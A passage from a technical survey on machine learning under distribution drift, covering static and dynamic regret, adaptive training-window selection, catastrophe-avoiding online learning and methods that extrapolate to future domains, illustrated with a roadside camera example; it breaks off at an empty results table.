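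Even with unlimited computing time, regret against this weaker adversary must grow at least as fast as √T in the worst case. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total past loss before minimising it, attains that rate if it has a solver for non-convex problems. Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, so extrapolation moderately increases regret as well as requiring much more computation.

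ERM, with or without noise, is therefore optimal in both versions of the game, although it often fails under real distribution shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues take this mismatch as evidence against the model. They suggest that reweighting may suit shifts between known subpopulations but may describe new domains poorly. For example, no reweighting of the photos, paintings and cartoons in PACS yields a pencil sketch, and no reweighting of images from the roadside camera's scratched lens yields the sharper images from its replacement.

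### Three learners on three streams

Static regret also has a weakness unrelated to reweighting, which appears when three learners play the bright-and-dark game for T rounds, each starting at b = 0. The first always plays b = 0, the one-shot minimax choice. The second runs ERM on all rounds so far, which sets b to the average of the past rounds' best settings. The third fits only the last round, so it plays b = 1 after a bright round and b = −1 after a dark one.

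One stream is always bright, another switches from bright to dark halfway through, and the last alternates between the two. The table gives total losses for T = 100.

| Learner | Constant stream | One switch halfway | Alternating stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax choice, b = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ERM on all past rounds | 1 | 102.5 | 107.1 |
| Fit to the last round only | 1 | 5 | 397 |
| Best fixed b in hindsight | 0 | 100 | 100 |

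On the constant stream, the two learners that update lose 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. The minimax learner loses 1 in every round because its choice still allows for darkness, which never occurs in this stream.

ERM adapts slowly after a switch. At round 51 it still plays b = 1 and loses 4. Ten dark rounds later its average is (50 − 10)/60, or about 0.67, and it loses 2.8. Even in round 100 it plays b ≈ 0.01, although the right setting has been −1 for 50 rounds. Its losses over the second half average about 2 per round, twice those of the minimax learner, which never updates. For any even T, ERM's total loss is close to T + 2.5. The last-round learner loses only 1 at the start and 4 at the switch, so its total is 5 for a stream of any length.

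The alternating stream reverses the ranking. The last-round learner is wrong in every round after the first and loses 4T − 3 in total. ERM stays near b = 0 and loses about T + log T + 2.5, so its excess loss over the best fixed setting grows at the logarithmic rate in the theorem.

On the stream with one switch, ERM's static regret was only 2.5 over 100 rounds, because the best fixed setting in hindsight, b = 0, had a total loss of 100. ERM's loss of 4 at round 51 added only 0.08 to the regret, since that same dark round raised the best fixed setting's total loss from 0 to 3.92. Low static regret guarantees that a learner does about as well as the best unchanging predictor, but that predictor may itself be bad. An operator who looked only at regret would not notice that ERM had failed to follow the change.

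*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) makes the same point with a different pair of losses, one replacing the other halfway through the T rounds. The best fixed choice loses T/4 more in total than the best choice for each half, so an algorithm can nearly match that fixed choice and still have a large shortfall in every round.

### Regret against a moving target

Dynamic regret replaces the fixed comparator with a sequence of predictors u₁, …, u_T, one for each round:

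DReg_T = Σ_t f_t(β_t) − Σ_t f_t(u_t).

If all the u_t are equal, dynamic regret is regret against a fixed predictor. If each u_t is the best setting for its own round, the comparator in the example has zero loss, so each learner's dynamic regret equals its total loss in the table. On the stream with one switch, dynamic regret is then 102.5 for ERM and 5 for the last-round learner.

The best setting for each round can be a poor target. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, observe that when the rounds are random samples from one unchanging distribution, the best predictor for each sample mostly fits noise, so a learner that followed it would overfit. If each round of the camera's stream were a single image, the last-round learner would overfit in this way even in steady weather. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer guarantees that hold for every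 comparator sequence, so that one theorem covers both stable and changing conditions.

No learner can keep dynamic regret sublinear on all streams. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each round is bright or dark. Whatever b the learner plays, its expected loss is b² + 1, which is at least 1, while a comparator chosen after each flip loses 0. Over T rounds, the expected dynamic regret is at least T. Any useful bound therefore has to depend on how much the stream changes.

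The usual measure of change is the path length, the total distance that the comparator moves:

P_T = Σ_{t=2}^{T} ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖.

In the example, P_T is 0 on the constant stream, 2 on the stream with one switch and 2(T − 1) on the alternating stream. The last-round learner's total loss equals 1 + 2P_T on all three, so it does best on the constant stream and worst on the alternating one.

Zinkevich introduced dynamic regret in 2003 and bounded it for online gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step down the slope of the latest loss. For convex losses, his bound is on the order of √T (1 + P_T). Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat √(T(1 + P_T)) in the worst case, and built one that attains it. If T is 10,000 and P_T is 25, Zinkevich's bound is 2,600 and the optimal bound is about 510, leaving out constants.

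The best step size depends on the path length, which is unknown. The algorithm Ader therefore runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and averages their parameters, giving more weight to copies with lower past losses. For 10,000 rounds, it needs only eight copies.

Besbes and colleagues measure change in the losses instead of the comparator. Their variation budget V_T limits the total change in the loss over T rounds, counting each round's change at the parameter setting where it is largest. If V_T grows more slowly than T, restarting an ordinary online learner at suitable intervals achieves sublinear dynamic regret, in effect by limiting how much past data the learner uses. If V_T grows in proportion to T, every algorithm has linear dynamic regret in the worst case. For strongly convex losses with noisy gradients, the best achievable regret grows as log T when the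 losses do not change and as √(V_T T) when they do. Even a budget that does not grow with T therefore makes the problem much harder in the worst case.

### Results since then

For strongly convex losses, the class in Rosenfeld and colleagues' game, path length allows a tighter regret bound, with a best rate of T^{1/3} P_T^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to obtain this rate. It compares the drifting target with a random one that jumps only occasionally but matches the drifting target on average, so a learner that copes with rare jumps can also cope with slow drift. For a stream with a few constant segments, the paper cites an algorithm whose regret is on the order of log² of each segment's length, summed over the segments. With one switch, that is far below the roughly T that ERM loses in the example.

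For the wider class of exp-concave losses, which includes the logistic loss on bounded predictions, the bounds also grow with the number of parameters d. Wang, Yang and colleagues' bound has a factor of d^{2/3}, which *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) lowers to d^{1/3}. With a million parameters, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

Interval regret also exposes a learner that fails to follow a change, by comparing it with the best fixed predictor on every stretch of rounds. Over rounds 51 to 100 of the stream with one switch, ERM has a total loss of about 101.5, while b = −1 has none. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) shows that a learner with the best possible interval regret does not always have the best possible dynamic regret. It constructs sequences of linear losses on which a learner's interval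 regret is optimal but its dynamic regret grows as T^{3/5} for a fixed path length, when T^{1/2} is achievable. Running an interval-regret algorithm over a larger region of parameters, with a suitably modified loss, restores the optimal rate.

*An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Jacobsen and Orabona, 2024) shows that, for linear losses, minimising dynamic regret against a changing sequence of T sets of parameters is the same problem as minimising static regret against one fixed vector, formed by joining those T sets end to end. The paper uses this equivalence to prove that a regret bound based on the squared lengths of the comparator's steps, rather than on its path length, is impossible in general. Such a bound would be much more favourable under gradual drift, because a hundred steps of 0.01 have a path length of 1 but squared lengths that sum to only 0.01.

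Under steady drift, the standard bounds also no longer guarantee sublinear regret. If grime on the lens moves the best setting by 0.01 every round, the path length is about 0.01T, so the bounds grow linearly with T. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) studies this regime, so it bounds the error in each round instead of the total. Linear regret need not mean poor performance here. With squared losses, a learner that copied the last round's best setting would lose 0.0001 per round. The total grows linearly with T but may be small enough to ignore.

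These bounds also describe the hardest stream with a given amount of change, and many real streams are easier. The alternating stream has almost the largest possible path length, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant by Hall and Willett that measures only the movement a given model fails to predict:

P′_T = Σ_t ‖u_{t+1} − Φ_t(u_t)‖,

where Φ_t is the model's forecast of the next comparator. With the rule "reverse the sign", Φ(u) = −u, P′_T is zero on the alternating stream. The bound for convex losses then falls to the order of √T, provided that the learner has the right rule from the start.

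Without such a rule, a learner can incur high losses on a domain it has already seen. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that standard switching algorithms learn each segment separately, even when a setting returns. Their guarantee for a roadside classifier would allow as much extra loss in its fifth winter as in its first.

### When one error is intolerable

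All forms of regret add up losses, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. Suppose instead that any loss above 1 in the bright-and-dark game means a fatal crash. The single-round view is then the right one, because the minimax choice b = 0 never loses more than 1 on any sequence of mixtures. ERM and the last-round learner both lose 4 in the first dark round after the switch, and they can't undo the crash later.

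Rosenfeld and colleagues accept this. They consider the single-round formulation suited to safety-critical applications in which even a tiny mistake is fatal, but far too conservative elsewhere. They mean regret to supplement that formulation and say it is "not intended to supplant" it. They add that regret has the clearest advantage when domains shift gradually and a learner can improve as it goes.

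The single-round guarantee is limited too, because it covers only the domains the developer allowed for. If a new lens made b = 3 the best setting, with a loss of (b − 3)², the supposedly safe choice b = 0 would have a loss of 9.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, keep the many rounds but change how the score combines them. They object that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour and assume that all mistakes are recoverable. In their model, the payoff μ_t in round t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product

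μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

A 99.9% chance of safety in each round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret in this model must therefore approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, because sublinear regret is not enough.

Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the time horizon grows. A road authority could apply the same idea by having the classifier refer unfamiliar images to a human operator.

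*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies the case without a mentor, where the learner may decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. The method prioritises avoiding irreparable errors and achieves sublinear expected regret. This result assumes inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover a stream whose domains keep changing.

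## How much of the past should a learner use when the data drift?

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' game, the learner saw each round's entire loss function, as if it had unlimited labelled data. In a real stream, each plough driver's report labels only one image, and by the time a few hundred reports have come in, the light and weather have changed. The learner has to pool recent examples to average out random variation, but older examples resemble present conditions less.

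### Statistical error and drift error

Suppose one labelled example arrives at each time step, drawn independently from that step's distribution, and the learner runs ERM on the last r examples. The learner's excess error is the gap between its error rate on the current distribution and that of the best classifier available to it. This gap has two sources.

Statistical error arises because the r examples are only a sample. It is larger for more flexible classes of classifier. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers can assign every possible combination of two labels. Linear classifiers with nine input features and an adjustable threshold have v = 10. Leaving out constants, the statistical error is at most about √(v/r).

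Drift error arises because the examples are old. If the distribution moves by at most D per step, an example from r steps ago comes from a distribution no further than rD from the present one. The bound on the excess error is then

√(v/r) + rD.

The two terms are equal when the window is r = (v/D²)^{1/3}, and each is then (vD)^{1/3}. No other window reduces the sum by more than a constant factor. The table uses v = 10 and D = 0.0001.

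| Window r | Statistical error √(v/r) | Drift error rD | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

At one image every three minutes, these windows cover five hours, two days and three weeks. The exact minimum error is 0.19, with a window of about 630 examples. Because the minimum error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, halving it requires drift eight times slower and a window four times longer.

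The term rD describes the worst case, in which every step moves the distribution in the same direction. Random drift can have a similar effect. In *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), the best parameters follow a random walk, and a learner that fits a window of recent tasks lags behind them. Under the paper's squared loss, the expected loss from this lag also grows in proportion to the window's length.

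In the one-shot setting, domains are exchangeable, so old ones remain as useful as new ones, and the 1/√N term in Blanchard and colleagues' bound shrinks towards zero as domains accumulate. Under steady drift, the bound stops improving. After a million examples, the learner in the table can still use only about a thousand of them. In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, Mazzetto (2024) calls this a significant difference from learning on independent, identically distributed data, where every further example helps.

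No algorithm can remove this limit in general. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proved that the excess error can be kept below ε only if the drift per step is at most on the order of ε³/v, which is the cube-root bound rearranged. The paper's algorithm tolerated less drift than this by a logarithmic factor. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed that factor, so (vD)^{1/3} is the best possible rate up to constants.

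### How to measure drift

The theory began with a narrower problem. *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991) assumes that the inputs come from one fixed distribution, that only the labelling rule changes, and that the labels contain no noise. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) showed that for linear classifiers no algorithm can tolerate drift above the order of ε²/v. The corresponding error is √(vD), or 0.03 in the example instead of 0.1. The error is lower because, without label noise, the statistical error falls roughly as v/r instead of √(v/r), so a window of about 316 examples is enough.

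In 1992 Peter Bartlett let the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift, which covers covariate shift, label shift and concept drift together. He limited the L₁ distance between consecutive distributions, which is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, objected that this distance can be large even when learning is easy, and that nobody can estimate it accurately and efficiently from finite samples. They used the discrepancy instead:

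disc(P, Q) = max_{h ∈ H} | L_P(h) − L_Q(h) |,

where H is the class of classifiers and L_P(h) is the expected loss of h on distribution P. Suppose a software update prints the date in the corner of every roadside image. Anyone can now tell new images from old ones, so the L₁ distance takes its maximum value of 2. If no classifier in H uses that corner, the discrepancy is zero and the old images are as useful as before.

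Discrepancy made the bounds tighter, but the learner still needed D to choose its window. This was unrealistic because, with one example per step, nobody can measure how far the distribution moved between two steps. A wrong guess increases the sum. In the example, an operator who guessed D ten times too high would use 215 examples, for a sum of 0.24, while one who guessed ten times too low would use about 4,640, for a sum of 0.51. A single D also has to cover the stormiest day of the year, which makes the window too short for all the other days.

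Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, removed the requirement for noise-free labels. Their method uses the longest window on which some classifier makes only about v mistakes, up to logarithmic factors. Further mistakes indicate drift when the labels are noise-free, but they may be ordinary labelling errors when there is noise, so the test no longer works. Hanneke and Yang listed the general case as an open problem in 2019.

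### Doubling the window

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved it with a short procedure:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. Measure the discrepancy between the last r examples and the last 2r.
3. If it is at most 4S(r), double r and return to step 2. Here S(r) is an upper bound on the statistical error, equal to a constant times √(v/r) plus a small allowance for testing several windows.
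4. If it is larger, or if fewer than 2r examples exist, stop and train on the last r.

With two labels, Step 2 takes a single run of ERM instead of a check of every classifier in H, provided that H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. The learner flips the labels of the newer r examples, leaves the older r alone, and finds the classifier with the lowest error rate on the combined set. The discrepancy is one half minus that error rate, so an error rate of 38% would give a discrepancy of 0.12. If both halves come from the same distribution, the flipped and unflipped labels contradict each other and no classifier does much better than chance.

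The procedure only has to decide whether doubling the window is worthwhile. It never estimates the drift error, which would require knowing the present distribution from a single example. By the triangle inequality, the drift error of the last 2r examples exceeds that of the last r by at most the discrepancy between the two windows. The learner can estimate this discrepancy to within about √(v/r) without knowing the present distribution, because each window averages over at least r examples. Doubling also lowers the statistical bound by a known 29%. If the estimated discrepancy is within the threshold, doubling therefore does not worsen the error bound used in the proof. If it exceeds the threshold, at least one of the last 2r distributions is more than S(r) away from the present one, so every longer window carries a comparable risk.

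The next table applies the procedure to the example, with S(r) = √(v/r) and chance variation ignored. If drift always goes in one direction, the discrepancy between the windows is rD/2, because examples in the longer window are on average r/2 steps older.

| r | Threshold 4S(r) | Discrepancy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.56 | 0.03 | Double |
| 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Double |
| 2,048 | 0.28 | 0.10 | Double |
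| 4,096 | 0.20 | 0.20 (slightly larger) | Stop |

The procedure settles on a window about four times the ideal length, with a bound of 0.05 + 0.41 = 0.46 instead of 0.20. This is consistent with Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee, which holds up to a constant factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most a constant times

min_{r ≤ T} [ √(v/r) + max_{t<r} disc(P_T, P_{T−t}) + √( log(log(r+1)/δ) / r ) ].

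The middle term is the drift that actually occurred within the window, in place of the assumed rD. The last term includes the extra error from not knowing the right window in advance, which is small because a double logarithm grows very slowly. If drift never exceeds D per step, the learner again achieves the cube-root rate, but without needing to know D. If there is no drift, the error falls roughly as √(v/T), as in ordinary learning.

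Mazzetto and Upfal also construct a case in between. The correct labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so the distribution moves by D at every step but is never further than D from the present one. A rule designed for accumulating drift has a guarantee of order D^{1/3}, about 0.05 in the example. The adaptive guarantee approaches order D, or 0.0001, as the history grows. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the trade-off by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

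### Constants and computing time

The proof multiplies the statistical error by a constant of 21. With 1,000 examples in the running case, this gives 2.1, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem describes how error scales but does not give a road authority a usable figure.

The threshold also makes the procedure slow to detect a sudden change. The measured discrepancy cannot exceed one half, so with v = 10 the procedure cannot stop before r = 1,024. Even if a change reversed every correct label, the learner would keep pooling old and new examples until it had about 800 new ones, which at the roadside camera would take 40 hours with every image labelled.

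*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a window. The method treats each classifier's past losses as a noisy signal and applies a Haar wavelet transform, which records the differences between neighbouring blocks of time at several scales. It shrinks all the differences towards zero, which removes those small enough to be noise, then reconstructs the latest value to estimate the classifier's present loss. This recovers Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to logarithmic factors and needs one run of ERM instead of a number that grows with log T. With a smooth loss, the training objective is also differentiable almost everywhere, which allows gradient descent.

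Their simulations suggest that the older method averages over too much of the past. On an oscillating signal with a known noise level, the older method's mean squared error was about 0.51 however noisy the data were, while the Haar method's ranged from 0.07 to 0.16. But when the methods had to estimate or bound the noise level, the Haar method did somewhat worse than the older one on a signal with random jumps.

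Another way to simplify the test is to compare only the classifiers that the learner might use. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, fit a model to each candidate window, then check it on every shorter, more recent window. A model passes if its loss there is not much higher than that of the model fitted to the shorter window. The learner uses the longest window whose model passes every check, so a change that affects only bad models need not shorten the window. The method has near-optimal dynamic regret for several kinds of loss. They applied it to nurse staffing with data on emergency visits in New York. Using data from more than six months ago cost twice as much as using only the previous week's, and the adaptive choice cut costs by 3% to 64% relative to various benchmarks. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026)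 adopts the same test for financial risk.

The choice of window also affects validation, because old validation data can favour a model that no longer works. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive window to estimate each model's current error and chooses between models in a knockout tournament. Baby and colleagues compared their wavelets with this method on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai, choosing among ten price models each month. With 1% of the data set aside for validation, the Haar version had a mean squared error of 0.072, against 0.079 for the adaptive window. With 5%, the adaptive window had a slightly lower error, 0.072 against 0.074.

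Computing time remains a barrier, because exact ERM is intractable for many classes. Mazzetto and Upfal allow an approximate discrepancy, but an approximation within a factor α can weaken the guarantee by a factor of order α². In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) give evidence that fast algorithms must lose some accuracy. They study linear classifiers when noise flips each label with a probability capped below one half. With unlimited computing time, the error can scale as D^{1/2}, as it does without noise. Their fast algorithm achieves D^{1/3}, and they prove that a broad family of fast methods, low-degree polynomial tests, cannot do better. At D = 0.0001, ignoring other factors, these errors are 0.01 and 0.046. Their algorithm also needs to know D, and they leave neural networks as an open problem.

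### Labels, dependence and large networks

All these methods learn from labelled examples. Mohri and Muñoz Medina define a second discrepancy that compares classifiers with one another instead of with the true labels. It can therefore be computed from unlabelled inputs, but it cannot detect concept drift.

Independence is a strong assumption for camera images, because those taken three minutes apart are often near copies. A thousand of them may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones, and √(v/r) then badly understates the statistical error. Hanneke and Yang allowed some dependence in 2019 but assumed a known limit on drift. *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) uses a window that adapts to unknown drift in networks whose present links depend on earlier ones. The window shrinks after substantial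 change and grows in stable periods. The result assumes a specific model of the dependence, so it does not apply directly to images.

Large neural networks have a VC dimension v too large for the bound to be useful. If v is a million and D is 0.0001, (vD)^{1/3} is about 4.6, far above any possible error rate. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, so a window length based on v would be much too long. Mazzetto's 2024 algorithm replaces the worst-case statistical error with one estimated from the data, though only for estimating a discrete distribution, such as the shares of an online shop's products in its sales. If the shop lists 10,000 products but 100 of them account for nearly all sales, the relevant error after 10,000 sales is closer to √(100/10,000) = 0.1 than to √(10,000/10,000) = 1. Mazzetto expects the approach to extend to other learning problems.

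*Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (Srikanth and Aggarwal, 2026) proves a regret bound directly for generative neural networks, which learn to turn random noise into new samples resembling the data. The learner keeps several networks trained on stretches of data with different starting points, and favours those with low recent losses. It does not need to know the amount of drift. Over T rounds, its dynamic regret grows as T^{1/3}V^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors, where V is the total distance the data distribution moves. This matches the best rate for strongly convex losses, although a network's loss need not be convex in its parameters. The proof assumes that batches are independent and that training always comes close to the best possible fit. It does not cover networks with standard ReLU units, and the bound grows with the number of parameters.

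The trade-off appears in trained networks. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared training windows of 100 to 2,000 examples for a network that detects unusual data. After a drift, the network with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest but eventually performed better. The paper's full method combines networks with different windows.

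### The present and the next example

Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the latest example, but a deployed classifier has to label the next one. Under slow drift the difference is minor, since one step changes any classifier's error rate by at most D, but the allowance for drift grows with every step the classifier stays in use. In the case of the roadside images, it reaches 1.44 after a month, or 14,400 steps. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so no guarantee remains.

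Mohri and Muñoz Medina, Huang and Wang, and Srikanth and Aggarwal all bound the loss on the upcoming distribution, but their methods still use past data as a substitute for it. When the images darken through autumn, a better choice of window can reduce the lag behind the trend but not remove it. Freund and Mansour obtained stronger bounds in 1997 by assuming that drift keeps a constant direction, so that older examples regain some value because they help show where the distribution is heading.

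## Can a learner predict the next domain?

Temporal domain generalisation relies on a looser version of Freund and Mansour's assumption that the direction of change is constant. Its methods look for a pattern in the source domains and extrapolate it past the last one, which helps only if the pattern continues.

### A turning boundary

Suppose each domain's points are spread evenly over a disc, and a straight line through the centre separates the two labels. The line starts at 0 degrees and turns by 15 degrees per domain, reaching 75 degrees in the sixth. The distribution of the points stays the same, so this is pure concept drift. If a classifier's line is Δ degrees from the true one, it mislabels the points in two opposite wedges between the lines, which are a share Δ/180 of the total.

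Pooled ERM sets its line at about 37.5 degrees, in the middle of the source domains. A learner that fits only the last domain sets it at 75 degrees, and one that extends the rotation sets it at 90. The table gives their error rates for three possible next domains.

| Next boundary | Pooled (37.5°) | Last domain (75°) | Extrapolated (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90°, rotation continues | 29.2% | 8.3% | 0% |
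| 75°, rotation stops | 20.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 60°, rotation reverses | 12.5% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Extrapolating gains 8.3 points over fitting the last domain if the rotation continues and loses 8.3 points if it stops or reverses. It therefore does better on average only when the rotation is more likely than not to continue.

Ordinary training-domain validation would pick the pooled line, because its error averaged over the six source domains is 12.5%, compared with 20.8% for the last-domain line. But the pooled line is the worst choice in two of the three rows. Holding out the sixth domain and forecasting it from the first five is a better test. It would favour the extrapolator, but it can't detect a reversal that hasn't happened yet.

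### Latent variables that evolve

Qin and colleagues look for the pattern in hidden variables. Their method, LSSAE, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. The code has a static part, z^c, and two parts that change from domain to domain. One of these, z^w_t, accounts for covariate shift, and the other, z^v_t, for concept drift. The model generates inputs and labels separately:

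p(x_t | z^c, z^w_t) and p(y_t | z^c, z^v_t).

For an image of a rotated 4, z^c would ideally record that it is a 4 and z^w_t the angle of rotation. In the disc example, z^v_t would be the angle of the boundary.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, learn to predict each changing variable from its own past. Training rewards good reconstructions and correct labels, and penalises any gap between the value inferred from a domain's data and the value the recurrent network predicted. A future domain supplies no data, so the classifier has to rely on the predicted value.

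Qin and colleagues found that training could be unstable, and suspected that the changing variables were distorting static information, so they limited how far the inferred variables may move between consecutive domains. This limit suits gradual changes, such as grime building up on a roadside camera, but not sudden ones, such as a new lens. The model also treats the two kinds of shift as independent, which would be wrong if the sharper lens led the road authority to redefine "snowy".

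### Imitations of the next domain's data

*Foresee What You Will Learn* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) generates training data for the future domain. Its method, directional domain augmentation (DDA), learns a transformation ψ that turns the features of domain t into imitations of those in domain t+1 and keeps their labels. The imitations are good if a classifier fitted to the real domain t+1 labels them correctly.

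With linear classifiers, the method first finds the least-squares classifier h\*_{t+1} for the real domain t+1. It then chooses ψ to minimise

‖Y^t − X^t ψ h\*_{t+1}‖²,

where X^t contains the inputs of domain t and Y^t their labels. A single ψ has to serve every consecutive pair of domains. Zeng and colleagues tried this on two-dimensional points with a boundary that turned 12 degrees per domain. A 12-degree rotation matrix has 0.978 on its diagonal and ±0.208 off it, and the method recovered 0.982 and 0.972 on the diagonal and 0.203 and −0.211 off it. Its accuracy on the next domain was 94.6%, against 59.2% for ERM.

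The linear version needs more domains than input dimensions, which rules out images. The full version replaces the matrix with an attention network, which builds each imitation from a weighted mix of examples from all the domains so far. During training, the method adapts a shared classifier to imitations of domain t+1 in a few steps, scores it on the real domain t+1, and adjusts every part of the system to reduce the error. After the last source domain, it adapts the classifier to imitations of domain T+1 in the same way, but without the scoring. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a consistent pattern across all consecutive domains, and mention tomorrow's stock market as a case where forecasting would be extremely hard.

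### Model parameters projected forward

As data drift, the best parameters for a model trace a path, which a learner can try to extend. DRAIN, an earlier method, does so with a recurrent network. FreKoo++, which Yu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, splits the path into trends and oscillations:

1. Fit a predictor with parameters θ(t_i) to each source domain, where t_i is the domain's date.
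2. Compress each set of parameters into a vector z(t_i) of 32 numbers.
3. Approximate the path of these vectors by a sum of 32 modes, z̃(t) = Re Σ_k a_k e^{λ_k t}, with λ_k = σ_k + iω_k. Here a_k sets a mode's size and phase, ω_k its frequency, and σ_k its rate of growth or decay. A mode with ω_k = 0 is a plain trend.
4. Give each mode a weight w_k between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the mode oscillates slowly and persists. The method learns the thresholds for "slowly" and "persists" from the data.
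5. For a future date t_s, run the persistent part forward, hold the remainder at its value on the last observed date t_T, and decode the result into parameters:

ẑ(t_s) = Re Σ_k w_k a_k e^{λ_k t_s} + Re Σ_k (1 − w_k) a_k e^{λ_k t_T}.

The formula in step 3 comes from Koopman theory, which describes nonlinear change as linear change in suitable coordinates. The formula gives a value for any date, so the source domains can be unevenly spaced and a distant forecast needs no intermediate steps. The turning boundary is an ideal case because its direction after t steps is (cos 15t°, sin 15t°), a single mode that neither grows nor decays.

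All the parts train together. As in DDA, part of the objective trains the model to forecast, by predicting each source domain's vector with the rule in step 5. Two penalties discourage persistent modes that grow and short-lived modes that are large. Exponential growth would soon ruin a forecast, and large short-lived modes are likely to be noise. On a synthetic dataset of two rotating crescents of points, the error rose from 1.3% to 9.7% when the modes could not grow or decay, and to 6.7% when every weight was forced to be 0 or 1.

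Yu and colleagues also bound the forecast's error. If no mode grows, the error in the persistent part is at most

ε_b + B (t_s − t_T) ε_λ,

where ε_b is the error in the modes on the last observed date, ε_λ is the total error in their rates and frequencies, and B is the size of the largest true mode. The bound grows in proportion to the forecast's distance. In the disc example, a learner that estimated the rotation at 16 degrees per step instead of 15 would add 0.6 points of error with each step. If modes grow, the bound is exponential. The proof assumes that the best parameters go on following the same modes, so it covers errors in estimating a pattern but not the chance that the pattern ends.

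### When extrapolation is possible

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, make the assumption of regular change measurable. They consider mappings that turn each domain into an imitation of the next, and take the one whose worst mismatch with any real domain is smallest. An environment is λ-consistent if this mapping's mismatch varies by at most λ from one domain to another. For any predictor h, the expected loss on the next domain is then at most

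R̃(h) + (G/√2) (√d + √λ),

where R̃(h) is the loss on the imitation of that domain, G is the range of the loss, and d is the mapping's average mismatch on the source domains.

This bound does not include the speed of change. Wang, Xu and colleagues compare the sequence 100, 202, 301, which suggests a next value near 400, with −20, 1300, 4, which gives no basis for a prediction. A boundary that turned 60 degrees per step would be as predictable as one that turned 15. Qin and colleagues instead limit the distance between neighbouring domains to ε. A small ε helps a learner that stays with the last domain, whereas one that extrapolates needs a small λ. The value of λ depends on the unseen target as well as the sources, so a learner cannot check it in advance.

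DPNets uses the average features of each class in one domain to classify examples in the next. In its developers' experiments with rotated digits, its advantage over ERM was greater when the domains were further apart. With steps of 3 degrees between domains, ERM scored 92.2% and DPNets 91.9%. With steps of 20 degrees, ERM fell to 53.1% while DPNets reached 83.8%. The number of domains also mattered. The two methods were level with seven domains, but DPNets led by 12 points when there were 19.

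In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) study a simpler remedy, giving ERM the time as an extra input. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 20% on odd days and 80% on even days. Both labels appear about equally often in the pooled data, so ERM without the time can do no better than chance, but a predictor that outputs 0 on odd days and 1 on even days is wrong only 20% of the time. They prove that ERM with time as an input approaches the lowest achievable error under two main conditions. The available predictors must include nearly optimal ones for future dates, and average past losses must become a reliable guide to long-run future losses.

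For some processes, no learner can make useful predictions far ahead. De Silva and colleagues describe a process with two states that, at each step, stays in its current state with a probability of, for example, 10%. A learner who knows this can predict the next state with 90% accuracy by predicting a switch. Ten steps ahead, the best possible accuracy is about 55%, and it approaches chance as the learner predicts further ahead.

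### Forecasting rotated digits

The standard test of these methods is Rotating MNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated a fixed angle further in each domain. Zeng and colleagues trained on six domains, from 0 to 75 degrees, and tested on the next three. The table gives the accuracies.

| Method | 90° | 105° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
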